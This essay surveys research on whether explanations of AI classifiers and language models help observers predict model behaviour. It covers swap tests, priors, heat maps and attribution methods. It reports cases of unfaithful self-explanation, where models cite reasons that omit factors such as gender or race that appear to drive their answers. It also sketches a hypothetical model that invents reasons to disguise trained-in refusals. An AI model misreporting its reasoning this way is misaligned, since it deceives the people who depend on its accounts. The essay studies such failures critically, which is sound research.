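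First, the predictions hardly depended on what the observers had read. On average, any two versions of the prompt led to the same prediction for 77% to 90% of texts, even when one version contained only the class names.

The quality of the explanations also seemed to matter little. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one concept method described its main pattern for "dentist" with dental terms. Another produced a pattern of academic words, such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", which counted against the class. The dental description is clearly more informative, but both methods had the same average score on these biographies, 0.712.

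The IMDB film reviews provide the clearest case. Given only the class names, every observer agreed with the correct label more than 90% of the time. But their agreement with the classifier was between 45% and 53% in every version of the prompt, about what anyone would get by judging the reviews correctly and ignoring the classifier. Telling an observer to reproduce the classifier's output, even where the observer would disagree with it, did not help, and scores generally fell.

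Explanations helped most on groups of emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger, annoyance and neutral, where the observers' own knowledge was least useful. Observers did worse on these without explanations, which left more room for improvement. We would not expect worthless explanations to help even here.

Poché and colleagues limit their claims. Their observers had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger or better models might use explanations more. The observers had almost certainly seen the tasks in training, and each explanation method may have failed for a different reason. The evidence also does not show that observers ignored the explanations, because high agreement between prompts would also occur if they processed the explanations but these contained nothing that would change their predictions.

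### Hiding the class names

One way to stop observers from solving the task themselves is to hide the class names. ConSim, an earlier method by Poché and colleagues, replaced them with labels such as "Class_1" and "Class_2". An observer may recognise a surgeon's biography, but it can only learn which label the classifier gives to surgeons from the examples or explanations. Differences between explanation methods were larger when the names were hidden.

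The 2026 paper tested this repair with a deliberately empty explanation that gives each class's name as the reason for choosing it. When the class names are visible, this amounts to saying that the classifier chose "surgeon" because of the concept "surgeon". Its score differed by only 0.2 points from the score with no explanation. When the names are hidden, the same explanation reveals that Class_0 means "surgeon". It then scored 2.2 points higher than the best concept method and 13.8 points higher than no explanation.

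The empty explanation is true, but it gives only the meaning of a label, not how the classifier decides. Once observers know what the labels mean, they can go back to solving the task themselves. The repair had therefore replaced one shortcut with another, in which explanations score well by revealing what the labels mean.

Removing class names from the explanations would not stop the leak, because a concept described as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" reveals which label means "dentist" almost as well as the word itself. Those terms may also correctly describe what the classifier responds to, so we cannot tell from the score whether a concept method did well because it described the classifier or because it revealed what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues recommend including the empty explanation in every test of this kind, since a method that cannot beat it has not been shown to offer anything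 more.

### How prior beliefs hide true explanations and help false ones

A task prior is what the observer believes about the right or likely answer before learning anything about the target model. It raises accuracy both with and without the explanation, but subtracting one accuracy from the other does not remove its effect. The prior also affects how much room is left for accuracy to improve and how the observer interprets the explanation.

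Suppose a classifier judges film reviews correctly, except that it marks every review containing the word "boring" as negative, even if the reviewer says that the film was never boring. It gets 95 of 100 reviews right. An observer who reads the reviews and assumes that the classifier is correct will predict 95 of its verdicts. An observer who is also told about the "boring" rule will predict all 100. This explanation is true and accounts for every mistake, but it raises prediction accuracy by only five percentage points.

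If the experimenter instead picks 50 reviews that the classifier got right and 50 it got wrong, the observer who assumes the classifier is always correct scores 50%, and the same explanation adds 50 points. The normalized gain is 1 in both tests, but in the first it depends on only five reviews.

Oversampling the model's mistakes therefore gives true explanations more chance to improve an observer's predictions. Pruthi and colleagues did this with their crowdworkers, and Poché and colleagues did it throughout. It is only a partial remedy, because an observer can make the same mistakes as the model, as the scores above 0.7 show. A stricter test would pick questions on which the observer's own guess about the model's answer is wrong, whatever the correct label is.

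An observer's priors can also make a false explanation useful. Suppose the loan model that decides by postcode is explained as approving people who seem dependable, and the postcodes are blanked out. The explanation is false and doesn't specify which details on a loan form indicate dependability, so the observer relies on a stereotype of someone with a steady, well-paid job. People like that tend to live in the listed postcodes, so the stereotype might match the model's decisions in 85 of the 100 cases. The observer who guessed "approve" every time scored 60%, so the explanation has a gain of 25 points.

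In the earlier version of this case, the false claim about income gave observers a rule to apply. Here the explanation only prompted the observer to use a rule they already had. The same words might not have helped someone who pictured a dependable borrower as an older person. A large gain in predictive accuracy can therefore depend on whether an observer's existing belief happens to fit the model's behaviour.

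### People's reasons and outsiders' guesses

Psychologists found this problem in how people explain their own behaviour. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which the reasons people gave did not match the causes of what they did. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When the experimenters asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned the pair's position.

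Another experiment compared people's reports with outsiders' guesses. Students read a job applicant's file and rated her on qualities such as likeability and intelligence. The files differed in details such as whether she had a strong academic record or had spilled coffee during an interview, so the experimenters could measure how much each detail affected the ratings. The students then reported how much each detail had influenced them, and people who had not read a file guessed how much such details would influence a judgement. For most of the ratings, the students' reports barely matched the real effects but closely resembled the outsiders' guesses. The exception was intelligence, for which both the reports and the guesses were accurate.

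Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own behaviour often draw on shared ideas about what plausibly causes what. These people's reports are correct when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. A correct or useful report is therefore not enough to show that someone had inside knowledge of their own reasoning, since an outsider could have guessed the same cause and helped a listener just as much. A listener who would have made the same guess gains nothing from the report, even if it is true.

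Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978) that such experiments asked people to report effects that the design had hidden from them. Each student saw only one version of the file, so could not notice what difference the spilled coffee made. Smith and Miller thought researchers should ask when people can report accurately on their thinking, rather than whether they can. Their objection also applies to language models, because a model that explains its answer to a question has usually not seen how it would answer an altered version of it.

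Even when people's reports resemble outsiders' guesses, people may still have inside knowledge of their reasons. If someone's real reason is the obvious one, an accurate report and a good guess will match. Comparing the two is most informative when they differ. Experimenters can make this comparison with language models by giving the observer an explanation that a different model wrote for the same answer.

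## Explanations written by a different model

A swapped explanation is one written by a different model and used in place of the target model's own. Mayne and colleagues describe a case where GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether an employee would leave her job soon. She was in her thirties, with a bachelor's degree and a low-paid, entry-level sales job, and had been at the company for at most two years. Both models answered yes. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the strongest reason, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited low pay and a junior position for someone of her age and education.

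In the follow-up question, the employee had a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. Five observers tried to predict GPT-5.2's new answer. All five were right when they read GPT-5.2's own explanation and wrong when they read Claude's.

Claude wrote its explanation to account for its own answer and had no information about GPT-5.2, so its text cannot be a report of what happened inside GPT-5.2. Here it also failed to help. But if swapped explanations usually do help observers, the help must come from something else, such as facts about the task or a resemblance between the two models. The swap test therefore divides the gain into two parts:

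Gain from own explanation = gain from swapped explanation + remainder

If an explanation written by a different model also helps observers predict the original model's behavior, that much of the improvement doesn't require access to the original model's own reasoning. Any further improvement from the original model's explanation might. Both models must have given the same original answer, because an explanation that argued for the opposite answer would mislead observers for that reason alone.

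### How much models' own explanations helped

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 target models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on seven datasets. Six are tables of records about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income and bank marketing. The seventh, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. The target model read a description of each case, chose between two answers and explained its choice. The researchers randomized whether the explanation came before or after the answer, so the results mix both kinds of explanation.

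In the six tables, each follow-up record differed from the original in at most two features. The paired dilemmas had the same types of characters but in different numbers. There were 7,000 pairs, 1,000 from each dataset, and five language models acted as observers.

Explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the target model. The normalized gain ranged from 11.0% for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. It rose with each increase in model size within the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models.

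The normalized gain varied greatly with the kind of question. Averaged over the target models, it was 42.8% on the diabetes questions and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored 33.7% overall but −30.4% on the dilemmas, where observers would have done better without its explanations. All the other Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen 3 models also had negative gains on the dilemmas. Because a model's overall score is an average, it can be positive even when the explanations make observers' predictions worse on a whole category of questions.

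The gain also depended on which text the observer read. The Qwen 3 models do most of their reasoning in a long trace before the reply. Mayne and colleagues compared these traces with the explanations in the replies and found the explanations more useful. The explanations averaged 135 words and the traces 722, so observers may have had trouble finding the relevant parts of the traces.

Some of the observers' errors were unavoidable, because the target models do not always answer consistently. To estimate the effect, Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly on every follow-up question and calculated the score of an ideal observer that always predicts the model's most frequent answer. This observer would reach a normalized gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for about 22 of the 64 points between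 the actual gain and a perfect score for Qwen3-32B, and about 9 of the 65 points for Gemma 3 27B.

The rest of the shortfall need not all be unfaithfulness, because even a candid explanation may not help an observer predict what the model will do. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing "arbitrarily" because the two outcomes were equivalent. If that was true, no observer could have reliably predicted its next choice. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to run the model again to check whether the choice was arbitrary.

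### Explanations that misled every observer

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predicted the follow-up answer wrongly after reading it. They report the rate for ten of the models. It was 15.1% for Qwen3-0.6B, 12.9% for Gemma 3 1B, and between 5.8% and 8.8% for the other eight.

In one of the moral dilemmas, a car could either continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women with the same occupations who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue, and both explained that a car should not actively steer into pedestrians. When the genders were exchanged, both models chose to swerve and kill the male pedestrians, although their explanation would lead an observer to expect the same choice as before.

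The principle applies equally to both versions of the dilemma, so it cannot explain why the models answered them differently. Each model answered each version only once, so a single reversal could be chance. Two models reversing in the same direction makes it more likely that gender, which neither explanation mentioned, affected the choice.

In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female manager earned more than $50,000. Its explanation cited mainly her occupation and didn't mention race or marital status. It reversed the prediction when the woman was Black and divorced. At least one of those two attributes seems to have mattered, but we can't tell which because both changed at once.

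The wider pattern gives little support to the idea that models hide social bias, even though these cases suggest it. In the income data, changing a person's race, sex or age did not make highly misleading explanations more common. In the breast cancer data, such explanations were 83% more common when the follow-up changed whether the patient had received radiotherapy. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the failures mostly reflect how hard it is to describe the factors most relevant to a task.

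The label "highly misleading" is also too strong for some of these explanations. The definition is based on how many observers predict wrongly with the explanation, regardless of what they would have predicted without it. If all five would have been wrong anyway, the explanation failed to correct them but did not mislead them.

### What survived the swap

For the main swap test, Mayne and colleagues used the top three models from each family (Gemini 3 had only two). They took the substitute explanations from other families and report using observers from outside the families of both the target and the explainer. This guards against observers favouring text from models like themselves.

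The table gives their normalized gains. The last column, which divides the swapped gain by the model's own, is a calculation from their figures.

| Target family | Own explanation | Swapped explanation | Remainder (points) | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 | 93% |
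| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 | 92% |

(The remainders come from unrounded figures, so some differ by 0.1 from the gap between the two columns.)

Roughly 88% to 95% of the gain remained when a different model wrote the explanations. The share was 84% to 97% with all 18 models included, and 72% to 90% when GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 exchanged explanations at four levels of reasoning effort. A model's own explanations did better in every comparison, and the confidence intervals for the difference all exclude zero.

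Observers without explanations were right a little over 70% of the time, which left just under 30 percentage points to gain. The remainder of 1.7 to 4.3 normalized points is therefore about 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points of accuracy, or 5 to 12 extra correct predictions in every 1,000.

Mayne and colleagues say they ran the test because a gain alone was not enough. Any plausible explanation might help, whoever wrote it, by adding context or by anchoring the observer to the original answer. They argue against this possibility by pointing out that a model's own explanations helped more than those swapped in from a different model. That difference means these effects can't account for all of the gain, but on their figures, they could still account for most of it.

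The observers' errors give some evidence of how a generic explanation could help. Without explanations, observers predicted too often that a small change in the record would change the answer. When the target model had kept its answer, they predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the observer. With the target's own explanation, this fell to between 12% and 20%. An observer who reads several good reasons for an answer will probably expect it to stay the same when one or two details change, and another model's reasons could have the same effect.

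### Why survival does not make the originals false

Some or all of that 90% of the gain may still reflect how the target model decides. A swapped explanation can describe the target's process correctly, even though the model that wrote it has no introspective access to that process. Language models learn from much of the same text and may weigh the same factors in the same way. If two models both judge diabetes mainly by glucose, an explanation from either one that names glucose as the main factor is true of both.

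Suppose a second bank's model uses the same list of postcodes as the loan model that approves applicants by postcode, and both models truthfully explain that they do. If the forms show the postcodes, an observer predicting the original model gains 40 points from either model's explanation. Replacing the original explanation with the second model's therefore doesn't reduce the gain, even though the original is faithful.

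Now suppose that both models still go by postcode but claim to approve anyone who earns more than £30,000. The observer gains 35 points from either explanation, but this time the original is false. Since 100% of the gain survives in both cases, we cannot use that share to tell whether the original explanation is true.

The two real cases above differ in the same way. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave different reasons for the employee's leaving, and swapping their explanations changed the predictions. In the moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave much the same reason and neither followed it, so either explanation would presumably have misled observers. A swap test detects differences between models' explanations, so it misses errors the models share.

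### What the remainder could be

Mayne and colleagues attribute the remainder to privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that others don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the idea with hunger. You know you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from your face or what you tell them.

Access to a hidden reasoning trace could produce such an advantage without deeper self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues reply that the Gemma 3 models have no such trace and still had a remainder of 1.7 points. The remainder also did not grow steadily when GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned for longer. They conclude that models' explanations contain information that nobody could derive from the models' inputs and outputs.

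The swap test does not support a conclusion that strong, because the models that wrote the substitutes were explaining their own answers and had not studied the target's inputs and outputs. A fairer comparison would be with an outsider who had read a few hundred of GPT-5.2's verdicts on employees, noticed that it usually predicts that new recruits will leave, and written an explanation on that basis. Such an explanation might match GPT-5.2's own. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a stricter standard, which Song and colleagues proposed because beating one particular external model is too easy. Under this standard, a model's self-report must be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

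Resemblance alone could also produce any remaining advantage of self-explanations over another model's explanations. Lindsey recounts a similar dispute in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Binder and colleagues had found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict it, and took this as a sign of privileged access. Critics answered that a model is better at predicting models that resemble it, and that it resembles itself most. They found no further advantage after controlling for resemblance. Similarly, GPT-5.2's explanations might help predict any model with similar criteria. Mayne and colleagues could have tested this with explanations from other models in the same family, but they excluded those models.

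Training experiments have given mixed results. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues found that a model trained to explain itself did so better than other models trained to explain it, even when those models were more capable. But *Would this change your answer?* found no such advantage. There, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned from 23,944 examples to predict how edits to a prompt would change one model's behaviour, and each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The paper suggests that the advantage may be fragile, or may need more training data to appear on such varied tasks. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access to a model's own workings is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

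Even if the remainder comes from self-knowledge, the model need not have observed its own reasoning. In a LessWrong summary of their work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues note that models may instead have learned facts about themselves in training. GPT-5.2 might have learned that it tends to give weight to short service, much as a teacher might know from past complaints that they mark harshly. An explanation based on such a fact could be correct about most of the model's answers but wrong about the one it is supposed to explain.

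A remainder can arise even when every explanation is false. Suppose again that two loan models base their decisions on the same postcodes. The target's explanation is that it approves incomes above £30,000, which matches 95 of its 100 decisions. The other model's explanation gives a threshold of £40,000, which matches 85 of the target's decisions. The gain is 35 points with the target's own explanation and 25 with the swapped one. The remainder is 10 points because the target's own explanation matches more of its decisions, even though neither model uses income.

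The remainder might also come from how an explanation is worded. One model judged that a breast cancer patient had a moderate risk of recurrence but would probably avoid it. From this wording, an observer could infer that the judgment was a close call and that slightly worse symptoms would reverse it, without relying on any of the reasons given. Another model's hedging would be less useful, because it reflects how close the call was for the other model.

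Some evidence suggests that this matters. Mayne and colleagues had the target models rate their own confidence, and explanations raised observers' accuracy by 11.9 points when confidence was high but only 4.5 points when it was low. The published observer prompts omit the rating, so any signal of confidence would have had to come from the explanation's text. But harder cases may lead to both low confidence and poor explanations, which would produce the same pattern even if the wording didn't signal confidence.

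A difference of about one percentage point could also come from the choice of observers. Mayne and colleagues write that they excluded observers from the families of both models, but the formula in their appendix for swapped explanations excludes only the explainer's family. If they followed the formula, different mixes of observers judged the models' own explanations and the swapped ones. The observers' average accuracy with explanations ranged from 77% to 84%, so a small change in the mix could create or hide part of the difference.

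The remainder is still better evidence of faithfulness than the total gain. Facts about the task that any competent model would mention should help equally in both conditions, so they cannot easily explain why a model's own account helps more. In the employee example, GPT-5.2 seems to have given weight to her short service. But her education changed along with her length of service, so confirming this would require a test that changed only one at a time.

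The target model had no incentive to misreport its reasons on any of these questions. Mayne and colleagues leave open how their results relate to cases where a model might try to conceal its reasons. They also warn that an average may not be enough assurance when safety depends on the worst case. Suppose the loan model explained each decision separately, truthfully citing postcode for 98 applicants and inventing a reason for the two whose refusals it had been trained to disguise. Even if the observer got both wrong, the gain would fall only from 40 points to 38.

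## Faithful explanations that observers cannot use

An explanation can also be true in every case and still not improve anyone's predictions. In an extreme example, Chen and colleagues imagine explaining a model by handing over its weights, the numbers set during training that determine every step of its computation. They count the weights as perfectly faithful because the model itself can act as the predictor and reproduce its own outputs. But the weights hardly help people predict anything, because people cannot interpret large tables of numbers.

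An observer may be unable to use a faithful explanation because it requires too much arithmetic. Hase and Bansal used a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 50 units each, to classify people's incomes from census records. Working out one prediction by hand takes 2,500 multiplications for the connections between those two layers alone. A laptop does this in a fraction of a second, so a person can use the weights to predict the model's output perfectly with a computer, but not practically by hand. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) treats the number of operations as a possible measure of this difficulty. It compares this number with how long people take to work out the output of decision trees, logistic regressions and neural networks, and how often they get it right.

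One could object that weights are not an explanation. A model whose whole process fits on one screen is a fairer test, because people can read a true and complete account of it.

### A price formula with two terms or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments of this kind with 3,800 people, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a model. One version of the model used two features:

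Price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version kept these three numbers and added terms for six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the formula for their version, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. In the first experiment, 1,250 participants studied ten apartments with the model's predictions and then guessed what it would predict for new ones.

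Participants who saw the two-feature formula guessed most accurately, and those who saw the eight-feature formula guessed least accurately, although their formula was just as true of their model. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same pattern. The poor result for the eight-feature formula is weaker evidence than the good result for the two-feature one, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned to test for it. They also compared that group with the other three combined, so their test does not show that seeing the eight-feature formula was worse than seeing no formula, though there is no sign that it helped.

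The arithmetic may explain why. For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, the short formula gives $350,000 + $925,000 − $260,000 = $1,015,000, a sum many people can do in their heads. The long formula requires six more multiplications and gives $957,560. Participants saw predictions rounded to the nearest $100,000, so both predictions appeared as $1 million. The two models' rounded predictions matched for all ten ordinary apartments in the test. Someone with the long formula could have ignored six of its eight terms and still predicted all ten prices correctly, so a less complete account of the model would have been more useful to them.

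People with the two-feature formula seem to have learned it well. In a pilot for a later experiment, participants estimated each apartment's price before they saw the model's prediction. Those with the two-feature formula made estimates closer to that prediction, perhaps because they had learned the value of a bathroom and a square foot from earlier examples.

Showing people the formula did not make them rely on the model more, even though they would have estimated prices better by copying its predictions. In three experiments, people who could see the formula of a two-feature model followed its predictions on ordinary apartments no more closely than people who used an eight-feature model with a hidden formula.

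### Failing to notice the third bathroom

The experiments also included an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The short formula values it at $1,516,000 because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People can tell from the formula that this price is too high, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the formula to design apartments that the model would overvalue. Yet in the first two experiments, participants who could see a formula corrected the price less than those who could not.

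In the third experiment, about 1,000 participants wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they learned about the model. This time, seeing the formula made no significant difference to how much they corrected the price. This may be because people are more likely to notice an apartment's odd layout if they look at the apartment before they see the formula.

The fourth experiment tested this idea on 800 people by warning half of them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula corrected the model less than people who did not, as in the earlier experiments. With the warning, there was no significant difference. This fits the suggestion that the numbers in the formula drew people's attention away from the apartment, although nobody measured attention directly. Another possible explanation for the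 first two experiments was that people had guessed the model's high price and then stayed close to their guess. That cannot explain the fourth experiment, which did not ask people to guess the model's price.

An explanation can help people predict a model's output but hinder them in correcting it, or the reverse. In the first two experiments, people without the formula apparently assumed that the model would account for the odd layout, so they guessed too low when predicting the model's price. The same mistake may have helped them give a more sensible price of their own.

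### Too little detail

Many explanations contain too little detail for a person to use, whereas weights contain far too much. In a 2020 study, for example, Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on 32 trained undergraduates, some of whom took part twice, and collected 2,166 predictions about two kinds of classifier. One kind classified film reviews, and the other used census records to classify people by whether they earned more than $50,000. The students predicted the classifier's outputs first without explanations and then with them.

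Only two results were clearly positive. LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11.3 percentage points, and a method called Prototype raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points, each with a margin of error of almost nine points. Hase and Bansal report 20 such estimates, which group the same data in two ways, so we would expect about one to look this clear by chance even if no method worked.

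LIME only approximates a model, so its explanations may have been wrong where they failed to help. This is much less likely for Prototype, a classifier designed to be explained. It stores training examples and gives each new review or census record the label of the stored example closest to it in the network's internal representation. Naming that example therefore accurately describes how the classifier chose the label. Yet in forward simulation, where students studied the explanations and then predicted the classifier's labels for other items, accuracy across the film reviews and census records together fell by 2.6 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Hase and Bansal suggest that these explanations may help only when people can see them next to the input. Some students also said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the examples.

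One review in the counterfactual test described "a bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", and the model classified it as positive. The closest stored example was a review that praised a first-time director. Students had to predict the model's verdict after "bittersweet" became "teary" and "rich with human events" became "vibrant with devoid events". The verdict changed to negative, but only seven of 13 answers across the different explanation methods were right. Knowing the closest example did not help much, because students could not tell why the model treated the two reviews as similar or which changes would alter the verdict.

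In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) found a related problem with heat maps of images. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of about 720. Participants saw five images with a classifier's decisions, predicted its decisions on seven new images, and repeated this twice with other images. Some saw heat maps from one of six attribution methods while they studied the examples, but nobody saw a map during the tests. Each condition had different participants. Hase and Bansal had tested the same students before and after giving them explanations, so some of the students' improvement could have come from practice.

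One classifier used the background, such as snow or grass, to tell huskies from wolves. In the last test, people who had seen no maps correctly predicted 62.9% of its decisions, while people who had seen maps from Grad-CAM, the most successful method on this task, predicted 84.1%. Three of the six methods significantly helped people predict a second classifier, which sorted leaves from two plant families. None of the six helped significantly with a third, which told kit foxes from red foxes.

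Colin and colleagues think that the maps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image influenced the model but not which features of those parts it used. If a map highlights snow, an observer can infer most of the model's rule. But both kinds of fox have ears, so a map that highlights an ear leaves open whether the model responds to a pointed tip, a broad base or something else. In support of this explanation, they found that methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The maps' complexity did not explain the failure.

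### Do higher faithfulness scores mean more useful explanations?

Colin and colleagues also scored each method's faithfulness with a standard automatic test called Deletion, which removes the pixels that the method rates as most important and measures how quickly the classifier's score drops. Methods that scored as more faithful did not help people more, and if anything they helped slightly less. Some of the methods that helped least with the wolves and the leaves were among the best on this test.

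The small number of methods limits this result, and so does the deletion test. Deletion scores depend on what the experimenter puts in place of the missing pixels, and that choice can favour methods that use the same replacement internally. The methods also produce maps that differ in appearance, so a more faithful map might have been less useful because it was harder to read.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided these problems by inventing both the classifier and its explanations. They showed 200 people jagged curves and asked how an AI would classify each one. A curve belonged to class A if a certain stretch of it contained a peak and to class B if that stretch contained a valley. The stretch moved from curve to curve, and similar peaks and valleys elsewhere made it hard to find. A heat map marked the stretch exactly for one group, but for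 three others it was shifted so that the overlap was 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the classes of 20 more from the curves and maps.

Here faithfulness did affect prediction. Average accuracy was 69.0% with exact maps, 62.5% with 85% overlap, 54.4% with 70% and 52.5% with 55%, where guessing would give 50%. The 70% and 55% groups did clearly worse than the group with exact maps, but the difference between the exact and 85% groups was inconclusive. So Colin and colleagues' finding does not mean that faithfulness is irrelevant to users. The differences between real methods may be too small to affect prediction, or other features of the maps may matter more.

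Only 23 of the 51 people given exact maps predicted at least 80% of the classes correctly, and many of the rest were near chance. The maps showed them where to look, but they had to work out that a peak meant one class and a valley meant the other. When asked what pattern the AI used, six of the 51 described only the highlighted areas and not the curve underneath. These six may not have understood what a heat map is for.

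Only 12 of the 23 people who predicted well named the rule correctly, while nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words. Baer and colleagues had no group without maps, so they measured how making the maps less accurate affected prediction, but not how much having maps improved it.

People's ratings of explanations are a poor guide to which ones help. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system reached its decision. For film reviews, they estimated that a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so they could not tell whether ratings were related to accuracy. Baer and colleagues found weak to moderate correlations between ratings and accuracy among people with exact maps, but mostly negligible ones in the other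 groups. People who cannot check whether an explanation is faithful therefore cannot rely on their sense of having understood it.

Professional users may not fare better. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including fraud analysts. They compared eight versions of Shapley values, a method that divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs. None made people's decisions more accurate, although explanations made people more confident. Standard faithfulness scores also did not track how clear or useful people found the explanations. Participants judged the cases rather than predicting the model's output, so this is only indirect evidence about predictive gain.

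### Observers who have already worked it out

A faithful explanation also adds little if the observer has learned the same thing from examples. In the leaf experiment, people without heat maps predicted 70.1% of the classifier's decisions after five examples and 78.6% after 15. People with heat maps from a method called Saliency predicted 83.2% and 82.4%. Their lead shrank from 13 points to less than four, mainly because the people without maps improved. Each group had only about 30 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the shrinking lead is no evidence that the maps became less faithful.

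At the extreme, an observer who had already worked out the loan model's whole list of postcodes from old decisions would predict its decisions no better after being told, truthfully, that it goes by postcode. Strong beliefs about the right answer can likewise leave no room for an explanation to improve an observer's predictions.

This cannot explain most of the failures above, because the participants had plenty of room to improve. Hase and Bansal's students started at 63% on the film reviews and 71% on the census records, and the people who saw no maps of the foxes never got above about 62%.

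An experimenter can often find out what went wrong by changing the observer's situation while keeping the explanation the same. If people fail with the eight-feature formula because the sums are too hard, a calculator should help them. A calculator would not help someone who overlooked the third bathroom, but a warning might. Neither would help with the foxes, because a map that highlights an ear leaves out the detail people need about the ear's shape. The map itself has to change, even if nothing in it is false.

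### Must an explanation be usable?

One might reply that an explanation nobody can use is not an explanation, and several of these researchers lean towards this view. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue that users' behaviour should define what counts as interpretable, and Colin and colleagues say that we understand a model's rules if we can use them to predict its output. The reply is convincing for raw weights, because someone who asks how a model works and is given its weights just has another copy of what they wanted explained.

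We can accept this and require an explanation to be both faithful and usable by the people it is meant for. The eight-feature formula then fails to explain the model to someone who has to do the sums in their head. Anyone can use the claim that the loan model approves applicants with incomes above £30,000, but it also fails because it is false.

The person with the eight-feature formula can predict every price exactly with a spreadsheet. If usability were part of the meaning of "faithful", we would have to say that opening the spreadsheet had made the formula a more accurate description of how the model works, even though neither the formula nor the model had changed.

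## Correct attributions that do not answer the observer's question

An observer with a spreadsheet can work out a price from the eight-feature formula, because the formula contains everything needed to do so. A feature attribution whose scores are all exactly right by the method's own definition can still leave out information the observer needs, and then even the most capable observer can only guess.

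### How SHAP and Integrated Gradients divide the credit

Two widely used attribution methods are SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), and Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). Both compare the model's output for an input with its output for a baseline that represents the absence of the features. For an image classifier, the baseline might be a black image. SHAP often uses the average output over a set of reference inputs instead.

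Both methods are complete, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs:

Sum of scores = output for the input − output for the baseline

If a loan model outputs 0.7 for an applicant and 0.2 for the baseline, completeness requires the scores for income, age and so on to add up to 0.5. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that this requirement gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. A score of 0.3 for income means that income accounts for 0.3 of the 0.5.

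Both methods are also linear. If one model's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of two others, each feature's score is the same weighted sum of its scores for those two:

Score for (a × f₁ + b × f₂) = a × (score for f₁) + b × (score for f₂)

So if a bank averages two models, and income scores 0.2 in one and 0.4 in the other, it scores 0.3 in the average.

SHAP starts from the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. It does this for every possible order and averages each feature's changes. Programs usually approximate these averages because the number of orders is enormous. In any one order, the changes add up to the difference between the baseline output and the actual output, so the averages do too. Linearity holds because every score is an average of differences between outputs.

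Integrated Gradients moves all the features together in a straight line from the baseline to the input. At each small step, it multiplies the slope of the output with respect to each feature by the distance that feature moves in the step, and it adds up these products to get the feature's attribution. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the attributions sum to the total change in output. The method is linear because the slope of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the slopes.

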